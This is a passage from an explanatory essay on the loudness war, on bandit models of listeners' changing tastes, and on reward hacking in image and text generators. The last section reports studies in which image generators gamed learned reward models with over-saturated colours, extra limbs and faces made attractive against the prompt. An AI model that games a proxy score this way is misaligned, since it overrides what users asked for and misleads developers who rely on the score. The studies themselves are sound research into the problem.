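Deruty's measurements do not support the claim, often made by critics of the loudness war, that it removed the contrast between quiet and loud music. Contrast can occur over a fraction of a second (microdynamics), as between a drum hit and the sound around it, or over many seconds (macrodynamics), as between a soft verse and a loud chorus. A piece can have plenty of one and little of the other. When Deruty compared Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" with a minimalist techno track by Plastikman, Nirvana's level varied more over two-second stretches, but Plastikman's varied more over a tenth of a second because of its loud, dry drums.

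Crest factor, which reflects microdynamics, fell. To measure macrodynamics, Deruty used the European Broadcasting Union's loudness range, which takes the loudness of a track over windows of about three seconds, ignores the quietest 10% and loudest 5% of the values, and measures the spread of the rest. Loudness range did not clearly decline after 1991, and a colleague found the same in 20,000 songs picked at random from the catalogue of the record company EMI. Deruty and Tardieu (2014) conclude that the loudness war made sudden sounds such as drum hits less prominent but left the macrodynamics "practically untouched". They suggest that if modern music tires the ear, changes in microdynamics are the more likely cause.

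Limiting can still harm macrodynamics, and Deruty says a limiter can reduce the loudness range of a particular track. He attributes the steady average to changes in the music itself. Rap and R&B often set a sparse verse against a dense chorus, and he finds larger swings in level in Lady Gaga's "Telephone" than in the Beatles' "Come Together". If he is right, engineers were limiting recordings that had more contrast to begin with, and a comparison between decades can't show how much contrast those recordings would have had without limiting.

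In Metallica's *Death Magnetic* (2008), the music didn't compensate for the compression. Its crest factors were extremely low for the collection, and its solid, distorted guitars kept the level stable for long stretches, so listeners heard little contrast at any scale. Many complained, and some who had bought the CD sought out a less compressed version of the songs released for the video game *Guitar Hero III*.

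### A game between two labels

If compression spoils recordings, labels seem to have a good reason to stop using it. *The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010) analysed the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple version, two labels are each about to release a song. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when people hear the songs side by side, the label with the louder song gains 2 points and the other loses 2. If the songs are equally loud, neither label gains or loses. A label that uses compression also loses 1 point because its song sounds worse.

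| | Rival stays quiet | Rival goes loud |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays quiet | 0 | −2 |
| Label goes loud | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The figures are the payoffs to the label choosing the row. Going loud gives a label 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays quiet, and −1 instead of −2 if its rival goes loud. Each label therefore does better by going loud whatever the other does, so both go loud and get −1, when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a label that understands this does worse by going quiet alone, because its payoff falls from −1 to −2.

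Comparison drives this escalation, even without habituation. In Martindale's theory, artists go further because audiences have tired of earlier work, but these two labels would make their songs loud even if every listener heard each song only once. Side-by-side voting on AI outputs could create the same pressure if some feature helps an answer win comparisons without making it more useful when read alone.

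Real labels can choose any degree of loudness, which changes where the competition stops. Suppose that each step louder than the rival is still worth 2, but the damage grows with every step: 0.6 for the first, 1.2 for the second, 1.8 for the third and 2.4 for the fourth. Both labels would take three steps and refuse the fourth, because its damage would exceed any gain. They would end up equally loud, each 3.6 worse off than if neither had started. Loudness can stop rising without any agreement between labels, so a peak in the measurements doesn't show that labels had solved the problem.

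### Testing the cost of compression

The cost of 1 in the game assumes that listeners dislike compression once it no longer makes a song louder. Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) tested this with remasters that critics and fans had widely condemned, expecting listeners to prefer the originals. They played 22 university music students 15 clips of 15 seconds each, in both the original and the more compressed version, at matched loudness. The students chose the original 54.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.12). They judged every pair twice and changed their preference 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers, so most of these choices had little to do with a stable preference.

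Readers of the journal raised objections. Harry Dymond pointed out that commercial remasters differ from the originals in more than compression, since engineers usually adjust the bass and treble too. He also thought that the 15-second clips were too short and that the study had ignored the common complaint that compressed music becomes tiring. Hjortkjær replied that longer clips would make the comparison depend more on memory, but agreed that compression might well cause fatigue without listeners being aware of it. The test measured only first reactions, so it would not have detected fatigue that develops over longer listening.

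The mastering engineer Bob Katz raised a problem with matching the loudness of compressed and uncompressed versions. When a soft passage builds to a climax, compression reduces the difference in loudness between the two passages. Matching the soft passages therefore makes the uncompressed climax louder, while matching the climaxes makes the uncompressed soft passage quieter. Katz said that he could make either version win by choosing where to match them, and that researchers should leave the subject alone. Dymond disagreed, because hard evidence of damage might help to end the loudness war.

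Campbell and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making their own versions of one unfamiliar ten-second recording of a pop band, varying only the compression. 130 listeners compared the versions in pairs at matched average levels. Compression used a ratio of 1.8:1 and limiting a ratio of 10:1, with moderate settings affecting 8% of the signal and heavy settings 25%. Listeners liked moderate compression applied to few sounds at a time, such as a single instrument. They disliked heavy limiting, especially on the complete mix. Engineers do roughly this to make a finished track as loud as possible.

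Together the experiments suggest that compression does only slight harm until it becomes heavy. None used clips longer than 15 seconds, so they provide little evidence about whole songs or repeated plays.

The harm from loud mastering may also depend on what listeners are used to. In an experiment from the 1950s that Campbell and colleagues describe, Kirk found that college students preferred recordings with the lowest and highest frequencies removed, perhaps because AM radio had accustomed them to that sound. After thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range recordings, one group chose the fuller sound significantly more often, while a group that listened to narrow-range recordings came to prefer those. If compression works the same way, a generation that grew up with loud masters might hardly mind them. The harm would then seem to shrink as loud mastering spread, even though the recordings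 were no better. Walther-Hansen speculates that listeners have become less sensitive to compression, but nobody has shown this by retesting people as Kirk did.

### Does loudness sell?

It is also unclear whether a louder master benefits a label. Vickers presents evidence against the idea that louder recordings sell better. But comparing sales can't settle the question, because the game would lead to a weak relationship even if being louder than rivals helped. Once every label has gone loud, few recordings are much louder than their rivals, and the advantages cancel out. Sales also depend far more on the artist and the song, which would make a small effect of loudness hard to find.

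Labels could also have made records louder even if loudness had no effect on sales, as long as they believed it did. In 2006, Angelo Montrone, a vice-president at a Sony Music company, complained in an open letter that engineers were making releases louder, sometimes against their will, to get the attention of industry executives. Loudness may often have been decided in an office, by comparing two masters that no customer had heard. When Guns N' Roses' co-producers chose among three masters of *Chinese Democracy* in 2008, they picked the least compressed, which surprised Bob Ludwig, the engineer who had made them.

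### Removing the prize

Loudness normalization offers a way out of the loudness war's prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs. It measures how loud each recording sounds and adjusts its playback volume to a common target, so a loud master no longer plays louder than other recordings.

The measurement comes from ITU-R BS.1770, a standard of the International Telecommunication Union. It filters the sound to reflect the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies and then calculates

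L = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(G₁z₁ + G₂z₂ + …),

where z is the average power of each filtered channel, G is that channel's weight (1 for left and right), and the constant calibrates the scale. The unit is the LUFS, and a difference of 1 LUFS equals 1 dB. To stop silence from lowering the average, the method divides the recording into blocks of 0.4 seconds and ignores those that are nearly silent or far quieter than the rest.

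The European Broadcasting Union's recommendation R 128 applies this measurement to broadcasting, with a target of −23 LUFS. It was partly a response to viewers' complaints about jumps in volume between programmes and advertisements. Streaming services chose louder targets, such as −14 LUFS at Spotify and −16 LUFS at Apple Music.

Suppose one master measures −8 LUFS and another −14, and both peak at 0 dBFS. Spotify turns the loud one down by 6 dB and leaves the other alone. Both now have the same average loudness, but the loud master's peaks have dropped to −6 dBFS, so its drum hits are half the height of the other's. The compression has gained its label no advantage in loudness. In the game, the loudness comparison is now worth 0, so going loud earns −1 and staying quiet earns 0, whatever the rival does.

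Normalization removes the incentive to master loud only if enough listening is normalized. If a share f of comparisons is made at matched loudness, going loud gains 2 × (1 − f) on average and still loses 1, so it is worthwhile whenever f is below one half. Listeners can usually switch normalization off, some services such as Bandcamp don't use it, and executives may compare raw files. Vickers therefore proposed that Apple turn on Sound Check, its normalization feature, by default, which would raise f without requiring any label to act first.

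### Have masters become quieter?

Deruty and Pachet projected that, between 2017 and 2026, most measures would return to their levels from before the loudness war. They did this by fitting a parabola to each measure's values since its peak and extending it. A parabola can't level off, so this method couldn't predict that masters would become a little quieter and stay there.

The evidence since then is thinner. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) found that masters cluster tightly around −14 LUFS, and that 91.55% of them are louder than Apple Music's −16. The tracks came from a website where mostly amateur producers check their recordings before release, so they may not represent major labels. The cluster at −14 would make sense even if nobody were trying to sound louder than other tracks, because services such as YouTube and Tidal turn loud tracks down but don't turn quiet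 ones up. A master at −18 would therefore play 4 dB quieter than one at −14. Labels would then have a reason to reach −14 but no reason to exceed it.

Some commercial releases are still louder than that reasoning would suggest. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) compares three releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way" and finds brickwall limiting in the choruses of the 2021 remaster, which came out after the large streaming services had begun to normalize loudness. It argues that playback devices and services apply normalization so unreliably that engineers still build the loudness into the file. One song is a small sample, and the paper also proposes a new audio format as the solution. Still, the argument is consistent with the condition on f, because an engineer who can't tell how people will hear a track has a reason to prepare for comparisons made without normalization.

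The BS.1770 formula only approximates human hearing, so two masters with the same LUFS value can differ in how loud they seem, and an engineer can adjust the balance of frequencies to make a master seem louder without raising its LUFS value. Normalization removes the advantage of a higher level, but not the advantage of other features that make listeners prefer a master in a quick comparison.

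## Bandit models of preferences that change with exposure

A streaming service has to choose which song to play next and how soon to repeat a favourite. Computer scientists study choices like these as bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options and learns how rewarding each one is only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, so researchers call the options arms.

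### Regret in the standard problem

The standard bandit problem has K arms, each with a fixed average reward. In each of T rounds, the player picks one arm and receives a random reward that varies around that arm's average. Trying unfamiliar arms often means less reward now, but a player who never tries them may permanently settle on an arm that isn't the best.

Regret is the reward lost against the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing arms:

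regret = expected total of the best policy − expected total of the player's policy.

If one song averages 6 and another 5, a service that plays the worse song in 100 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100. Regret usually keeps growing, so guarantees limit how fast it grows. With K songs and T rounds, good algorithms for the standard problem keep regret to roughly √(KT), ignoring constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can beat that rate on every problem. For 10 songs and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 316.

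In the notation of the first section, the standard bandit problem assumes that r(x, h) does not depend on h, so the best policy is to play one song forever. If exposure matters, the best policy is usually a changing sequence of songs, and regret has to measure the loss against that sequence. In the three main families of models that allow for this, reward depends on different parts of h: how often someone has heard a song, how long ago they last heard it, or a level of satiation that rises with each hearing.

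### Rotting bandits

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) assumes that a song's expected reward depends only on how many times the service has played it. The nth play of song i gives an average reward of μᵢ(n), which never rises as n increases.

If the service knows these curves, the greedy policy, which always plays the song with the highest immediate reward, is optimal. A song's reward never rises with repeated plays, so over T rounds the greedy policy collects the T highest rewards available across all songs. For example, the jingle from the first section earns 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 on its first five plays. If another song always earns 5.5, the greedy policy plays the jingle three times and then switches, for a total of 32 over five rounds, compared with 30 for the jingle alone.

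A service that doesn't know the curves has to estimate them from past plays, and old plays can mislead it. In one of Levine and colleagues' simulations, one arm earns 1 on each of its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 from then on, while another always earns 0.5. A player who chose the arm with the highest average past reward would have to play the first arm 37,500 more times after the drop before its average fell to 0.5. The simulation lasts 30,000 rounds, so this player would never switch, and would lose 0.1 in each of the last 22,500 rounds, or 2,250 in total.

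Levine and colleagues' algorithm plays every arm M times, then always picks the arm with the highest average reward over its latest M plays. A small M makes the average noisy, while a large M includes out-of-date rewards. For K arms and T rounds, they make M grow in proportion to (T/K)^(2/3) and prove that regret then grows no faster than about K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is 1,000 for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds.

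Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, improved this by using windows of every length. Their algorithm compares the songs on their latest play, then on the average of their latest two, three and so on, and at each step drops any song that is clearly worse than the best. It stops when the window covers the whole history of one of the remaining songs, and plays that song. Short windows catch sudden drops, and long ones detect small but steady differences. The regret is at most

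13σ(√(KT) + K)√(log T) + 2KL,

where σ measures the randomness of the rewards and L is the largest amount a song can lose in one play. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate for songs that never wear out. However, the constants are large. With 10 songs, 10,000 rounds and σ = 1, the first term alone is about 12,900, or more than a point per round, so the guarantee is better evidence of how regret grows than of how much a service would lose.

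Rotting bandits suit a joke or news story that nobody wants twice, but not a song that recovers after a break. The greedy policy can also fail if some rewards decline with time instead of with use. Suppose a song earns 10 on each of its first five plays and nothing afterwards, while a holiday song earns 6 in each of the first five rounds and nothing afterwards. Over ten rounds, the greedy policy earns 50 by playing the ordinary song first. Playing the holiday song first earns 30 + 50 = 80. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that the greedy policy can fail when both kinds of decline are present, even if every current reward is known. It also proves a limit on how well any learner can do, because nobody can tell in advance which decline will come first.

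### Recharging bandits

Nicole Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg who co-wrote the two-selves model) introduced recharging bandits in 2018. In her talk *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica describes an arm's expected reward as an increasing, concave function of the time since its last play. If the service plays song i after a gap of τ rounds, the expected reward is pᵢ(τ). Because the function is concave, each extra round of waiting adds no more than the one before.

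Suppose a listener's favourite song gives a reward of 5, 9, 12, 14 or 15 after a wait of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 rounds, where a wait of 1 means playing it twice in a row. Longer waits don't increase the reward. A second song always gives 5.5 and fills the rounds in between.

| Schedule | Points in one cycle | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite every round | 5 | 5.00 |
| Favourite every 2nd round | 9 + 5.5 = 14.5 | 7.25 |
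| Favourite every 3rd round | 12 + 11 = 23 | 7.67 |
| Favourite every 4th round | 14 + 16.5 = 30.5 | 7.63 |
| Favourite every 5th round | 15 + 22 = 37 | 7.40 |
| Second song every round | 5.5 | 5.50 |

A single test on a rested listener would score the favourite at 15 and the second song at 5.5. A service that therefore played only the favourite would average 5, which is worse than never playing it.

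The greedy policy does much better but is not optimal. Right after the favourite, it plays the second song, which earns 5.5, because repeating the favourite would earn only 5. In the next round the favourite would earn 9, so it plays the favourite again, and it keeps alternating for an average of 7.25 per round. It goes wrong by comparing 9 with 5.5 without counting the future reward it loses by resetting the favourite's wait. Over six rounds, it plays the favourite three times and earns 43.5 in total, while the schedule that waits one round longer plays the favourite twice and earns 46.

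No irregular schedule can do better than playing the favourite every third round, apart from a one-off gain from starting with a rested listener. Playing the favourite τ rounds after its last play earns p(τ) − 5.5 more than playing the second song would. Divided by τ, that gain is 1.75 per round for a wait of 2, about 2.17 for a wait of 3 and 2.13 for a wait of 4, so mixing in other waits can only lower the average.

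With many songs, the ideal waits conflict. If three songs each do best every second round, they can't all have their ideal schedule. Finding the best timetable is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large catalogue. Immorlica and Kleinberg's approximation can get as close to the best total as the user wants, but getting closer takes more computing. It first works out how often to play each song as if conflicts didn't matter, then fits these frequencies into a real timetable. They also showed how to use it when the curves are unknown, with regret that grows more slowly than T.

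Their approximation relies on concave curves, and so does the guarantee for the greedy policy, which earns at least half the best possible total when the curves are concave but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which one arm earns 1 after a rest but almost nothing if played twice in a row, while another always earns 0. If "almost nothing" is 0.01, the greedy policy plays the first arm in every round, because 0.01 beats 0, and earns 1.99 over 100 rounds. Alternating the two arms earns 50. Some pleasures plausibly recover like this, such as a film that is tedious the next day but enjoyable a year later.

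*Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) drops the requirement of concavity and assumes only that waiting never lowers a song's reward and that the reward stops rising after some known wait. Its method chooses what share of rounds to give each song at each wait. The shares can't add up to more than all the rounds, and a song's waits can't add up to more than the time available. This gives an upper limit on what any timetable can earn, which is exactly 7.67 in the example above. It also gives nearly every song a single ideal wait, and the method then interleaves the songs at roughly those intervals. In the long run, the resulting timetable earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. The best previous guarantee for one song at a time under such general conditions was 25%.

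### Rebounding bandits

Recharging bandits count only the wait since the last play, so a song that someone has heard once and a song they have heard twenty times in a row recover equally after a day off. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead give each song a satiation level s that builds up and fades:

s(t) = γ × [s(t − 1) + u(t − 1)] + noise

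reward = b − λ × s(t).

u is 1 if the service played the song in that round and 0 if it did not. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much satiation carries over to the next round, λ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment, and b is the reward when s is 0.

Without noise, a song with b = 10, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 earns 10, 8.5, 7.75 and about 7.4 on four plays in a row, and would approach 7 if the plays continued. After two rounds off, it would earn 9.3. Because satiation adds up, a song that the service had played only once would earn closer to 10 after the same break.

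The greedy policy is optimal if all songs have the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. It then plays the songs in rotation, which doesn't require the service to know the three numbers. This would explain why people switch between equally good brands without any plan. When songs differ, the greedy policy can be suboptimal. For example, suppose two songs have γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, with b = 6.875 for the better one and 6 for the other. Over four rounds, the greedy policy plays the better song three times, after which the two are tied at 6, for a total of 25.375. Playing the weaker song in the third round gives the better one time to recover and raises the total to 25.75.

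Planning far ahead avoids such losses but is slow, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a simulation with five arms and 30 rounds, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best sequence. Planning up to 15 rounds at a time took less than two seconds and earned nearly as much reward.

Their learning algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, begins by playing each song many times in a row. It then estimates γ and λ by fitting a line that predicts each drop in reward from the previous one, and uses them to plan a few rounds at a time. Its regret grows at a rate of about √K × T^(2/3), but this is a weaker kind of regret than the one defined above. It compares the algorithm, every w rounds, with the best plan for the next w rounds, starting from the satiation that the algorithm has already caused. If the service has made a listener tired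 of every song, the best plan also starts with a listener who is tired of every song. Low regret therefore doesn't show that the service avoided causing this satiation, unless w covers all the rounds.

### Learning the curves from listeners

In the two-song example, measuring the favourite once at each wait from 1 to 5 takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 rounds. If a listener's scores typically vary by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to the wait, 25 measurements at each wait would reduce the error to about 0.4 points and take 375 rounds. The listener loses little enjoyment, because the second song can fill the gaps. Each set of 15 rounds earns 110 points, compared with 115 for the best schedule, so all 375 rounds lose only 125 points. Small errors in the curve don't matter much either, because playing the favourite every fourth round instead of every third loses only 0.04 points per round.

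Leqi and colleagues' exploration phase would be much harder on a listener. With five songs and 10,000 rounds, it plays each song about 93 times in a row. In the chorus experiment described earlier, 20 plays in a row were enough to spoil a favourite song for at least three weeks. Leqi and colleagues need evenly spaced plays because γ's effect depends on the time between plays. They also analyse a version that explores by playing the songs in rotation.

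Existing listening records are a poor substitute for such experiments. A service normally repeats a song soon when it expects the listener to want it, so the records show short waits mostly for people and songs for which quick repetition works well. Leqi and colleagues also note that people with strong opinions are more likely to leave ratings. To estimate the curves fairly, a service would need to choose some waits at random.

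The models also assume that the service controls the listener's whole exposure history. Leqi and colleagues read b directly from the first play, when satiation is assumed to be zero. If the listener had already been hearing the song on the radio all week, this estimate of b would be too low. Learning a separate curve for each person would avoid the misleading averages described earlier, but playing 10,000 three-minute songs even once each takes 500 hours.

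### Liking that grows and boredom that spreads

In mere-exposure experiments, songs become more enjoyable than they were at first, but none of the models so far allows this. Suppose a service chooses between a song that always earns 6 and item B from the first section, which starts at 5 and gains half a point with each play until it reaches 7. The greedy policy never plays B. Over 100 rounds it earns 600, while playing only B earns 695. Growing rewards are much harder to learn than shrinking ones, even without randomness, because a song's early scores may not indicate how good it will become.

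Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, combine growing familiarity with short-term annoyance in a model of advertising. An ad's reward has two parts: a benefit B(i), which depends only on how many times the viewer has already seen the ad, and a penalty for recent showings. The ith showing, at time tᵢ, earns

R(i) = B(i) − γ × Σ δ^(tᵢ − tⱼ),

where the sum covers all earlier showings j. Here γ sets the size of the penalty, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it fades. If the number of showings is fixed, the B terms add up to the same total whatever the timing, so the best schedule depends only on δ.

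When the penalty fades quickly, the best schedule is close to even spacing. When it fades slowly, the best schedule bunches showings at the start and end, because a showing at either end has others on only one side and so is further from them on average. For example, with four showings in 10 units of time and δ = 0.98, the penalties sum to 5.37γ with even spacing and 5.27γ with two showings at the start and two at the end. This gain is only about 2%, and the simple version of the model allows two showings at the same instant, which would annoy a real viewer.

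Darmasubramanian and colleagues cite earlier research that put δ at 0.98 in real settings, and other work that put it between 0.7 and 0.99. These values mean little without a unit of time, because at 0.98 the penalty halves every 34 units, which is about half an hour if the unit is a minute and about a month if it is a day.

Another omission is spillover, in which playing one item changes the appeal of similar ones. Leqi and colleagues give the example of a diner who is sick of one restaurant's pizza and avoids another pizzeria too. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) links the arms in a network, so that choosing one also raises or lowers the rewards of the arms linked to it. A service with millions of songs would have to know a vast number of links.

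The latest models describe each item by its features instead. In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025), a hidden state changes with every action, and the reward depends on how well the current action fits the state. In a one-feature version, let u be the amount of guitar in a song and x the listener's current appetite for guitar. Suppose x halves each round and then drops by u, and a song's reward is u × x. After a song with u = 1, x falls from 0 to −1. Another guitar song with u = 0.8 would earn −0.8, while a piano piece with u = 0.1 would earn −0.1. If x rose by u instead, the model would describe a growing taste for guitar.

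The 2025 method first chooses actions at random to learn how the state behaves, then commits to a fixed sequence. Its regret over T rounds grows as about T^(2/3). *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about √T by learning throughout. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be 1,000 instead of 10,000.

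Old actions have less and less influence, so their method ignores any older than some number of rounds, m. It divides time into blocks and uses the first m rounds of each block to replace whatever came before with a known history. The remaining rounds show the effects of a sequence that the service chose. Before each block, the method estimates the total reward of every possible sequence, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the sequence with the highest result. The chosen sequence either looks good or is one the service knows little about, and playing it is useful in both cases.

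The proof assumes that a computer can find the best block exactly. Hwang and colleagues leave this as an open problem, though they suggest that approximate methods could work in practice. The regret compares the algorithm with the best sequence fixed in advance, not with one that responds to the listener. The model's hidden state starts at zero, so every song has an expected reward of 0 in the first round. The model can describe how someone's taste changes, but it has no separate term for what they liked to begin with.

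### Simulated listeners

The Levine, Leqi and Hwang groups all tested their algorithms on simulated rewards. Hwang and colleagues used two invented systems with four hidden dimensions, and their method beat the 2025 method in both. Such tests can show that an algorithm learns efficiently if its model is right, but not whether the model is right, because the simulated listeners follow the formulas that the algorithm assumes.

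The evidence from real behaviour mostly concerns the models' assumptions. Levine and colleagues cite research showing that people click on articles less as exposures add up. Leqi and colleagues cite a model of people's activity records that switches between states of strong interest and boredom. Neither finding shows that a schedule based on a fitted curve would please listeners more than a simple rule, such as never repeating a song within an hour. A service could test this by randomly assigning listeners to one or the other for several months.

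Some psychological findings count against the formulas. According to the habituation list, repetition after a response has levelled off can still delay its recovery. In a rebounding bandit, satiation also levels off, but further plays then don't affect how quickly it fades. None of these models accounts for the listeners who recovered their liking for the chorus after recalling other musicians either, because only their thoughts had changed.

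### Lasting changes of taste

Hwang and colleagues' guarantee requires the influence of every action to shrink by at least a fixed proportion over time. The guarantee weakens as this decay slows, and disappears if the influence never fades. If a state keeps 95% of its value each round instead of 30%, one of the two terms in the regret bound becomes about 23 times as large, and for 10,000 rounds the theory's recommended m rises from about 4 rounds to 90. Rebounding bandits also require γ below 1, so a listener always returns to the same b. Neither model can represent someone who acquires a permanent love of jazz or permanently loses interest in pop. Rotting bandits allow permanent change, but showing an item can only lower that item's own reward.

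Adding lasting changes would make the models more realistic, but it would make low regret a more doubtful goal. In Carroll and colleagues' example, showing Bob only conspiracy theories for ten rounds would earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If other videos earn 0, a service that never showed him conspiracy theories, as he originally wished, would have a regret of 800, and one that converted him immediately would have none.

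## What approval-trained image and text models exaggerate

When a listener tires of a song, the bandit algorithm recommending it receives a lower reward. Most image and text generators get no such correction during training, because they learn to raise the score given by a reward model that developers fix beforehand. The comparisons used to train that reward model cover a limited range of outputs, and training can push a generator well outside that range.

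### Why a learned score invites exaggeration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's liking for a picture at first sight follows an inverted U in its colour saturation s, L(s) = 9 − 0.25(s − 6)². Raters compared only pictures with saturations from 2 to 5, all on the rising side of the curve. In that range, the straight line R(s) = 2.75 + 1.25s stays within about 0.3 points of people's liking. A reward model that learned this line would predict the raters' choices well, and nothing in the data would show that liking peaks at 6.

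| Saturation | Reward model's score | People's liking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.25 | 5 | Least saturated picture that raters compared |
| 5 | 9 | 8.75 | Most saturated picture that raters compared |
| 6 | 10.25 | 9 | Superstimulus |
| 8 | 12.75 | 8 | Reward hacking |
| 10 | 15.25 | 5 | Reward hacking |

At a saturation of 6, the picture is more saturated than any the raters saw, and people do prefer it at first sight, so it is a superstimulus. Each step beyond 6 raises the reward model's score but makes people like the picture less, which is reward hacking. By 10, people like it no more than the dullest picture in the comparisons. Because the score rises steadily throughout, a developer can only distinguish the superstimulus from reward hacking by showing the new pictures to people. Collecting more comparisons between 2 and 5 would not help.

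How far training moves the model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's saturations form a bell curve centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the centre to m, the average penalty is β(m − 3.5)²/2, so the training score is highest at m = 3.5 + 1.25/β. With β = 0.5, the average saturation is 6, which happens to be ideal. With β = 0.25, it is 8.5, where the reward model's score is 13.4 but people's liking is only 7.4.

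Comparisons train a reward model on what separates winners from losers, so it tends to learn which direction of change people prefer but not where that preference stops, much as in peak shift. Real reward models are neural networks that weigh many features at once, though, and their scores could also flatten or fall for outputs outside the range of the comparisons.

### Vivid colours and extra limbs

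Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator with several rewards, including HPS, a reward model based on people's rankings of images. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and made the colours more vivid, until the pictures looked unrealistic and over-saturated. The pictures also matched their prompts less well. Scores from PickScore, another preference model, did not consistently improve, which suggests that the generator was learning what HPS rewarded rather than what people in general like.

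Another fault appeared under every reward, including those that only checked whether a picture matched its prompt. The generators drew tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To investigate, Hong and colleagues tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and the best existing reward model did so in 68%. This problem differs from the saturation example because the reward models didn't favor extra limbs but barely penalized them, so a generator could draw them while raising its score in other ways.

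Hong and colleagues then built an additional reward from about 200 example images, and this reward picked the faultless image 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the generator's realism score on one benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The distorted rackets are a clear case of reward hacking, but the vivid colours are a less clear one because some viewers may like them at first sight.

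### Attractive faces

There is direct evidence that people share the reward models' preference in faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and then everyone rated each face's attractiveness.

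To rule out differences in realism, Mannering and colleagues looked at how each person ranked the two real photographs in a set. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked only about image quality, and this tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. But people rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so a high ranking may have influenced some of the ratings.

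The researchers then simulated how this would affect a leaderboard. Sites that rank image models by votes usually use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. The researchers entered the less attractive real photographs as one competitor and the more attractive AI faces as the other, then replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. The AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. When the real photographs were the more attractive set, they led by only about 12 points, but their advantage in attractiveness was also smaller (10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 34 for the AI faces).

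Reward models had the same bias. Mannering and colleagues used software to change one feature at a time, such as hair colour or nose shape, in 100 faces and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference models (0.49 to 0.68). The correlation was weakest in the fifth, ImageReward (0.30), possibly because its raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates in either of two comparison models that had not been trained on human preferences.

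The bias also changes what generators produce. A generator turns random noise into a picture, and a program can adjust the noise to raise the picture's score from the reward model. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 such adjustments raised the average attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, as measured by another model. The reward model's score also depends on the prompt, so it should have fallen as the faces stopped matching the prompt, but it rose.

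The same picture can therefore be a superstimulus for one person and reward hacking for another. A rater who sees it beside a plainer face will probably vote for it, but it isn't what the person who asked for an unattractive face wanted.

Limiting the search reduces the damage to realism. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) does this by keeping the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Mannering and colleagues instead correct the score by adding a multiple of the face's attractiveness, chosen to make the score and attractiveness nearly independent. In one test this cut the correlation between them from 0.33 to 0.09. This kind of correction works only for a feature that someone has already identified.

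### Requests that lose to the score

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models accept deliberately ugly pictures. They wrote 300 prompts asking for features such as harsh lighting, clashing colours or smudged objects, and generated one picture from each prompt and another from an ordinary version of it. The reward models had to choose the picture that fitted the unusual prompt. HPSv3, a later version of HPS, chose correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, which matches images to text and is not trained on preferences, chose correctly 97% of the time, so the prompts were not too difficult to understand. A language model decided which answer was correct, but its judgements agreed well with human raters.

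Angry faces did even worse, with HPSv3 preferring them to happy ones only 19% of the time when the prompt described an angry face. Its scores for about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, below those of most current image generators. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images often get 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues accept that HPSv3 works as intended, as a measure of general appeal, but they object to using it to overrule what a user has asked for.

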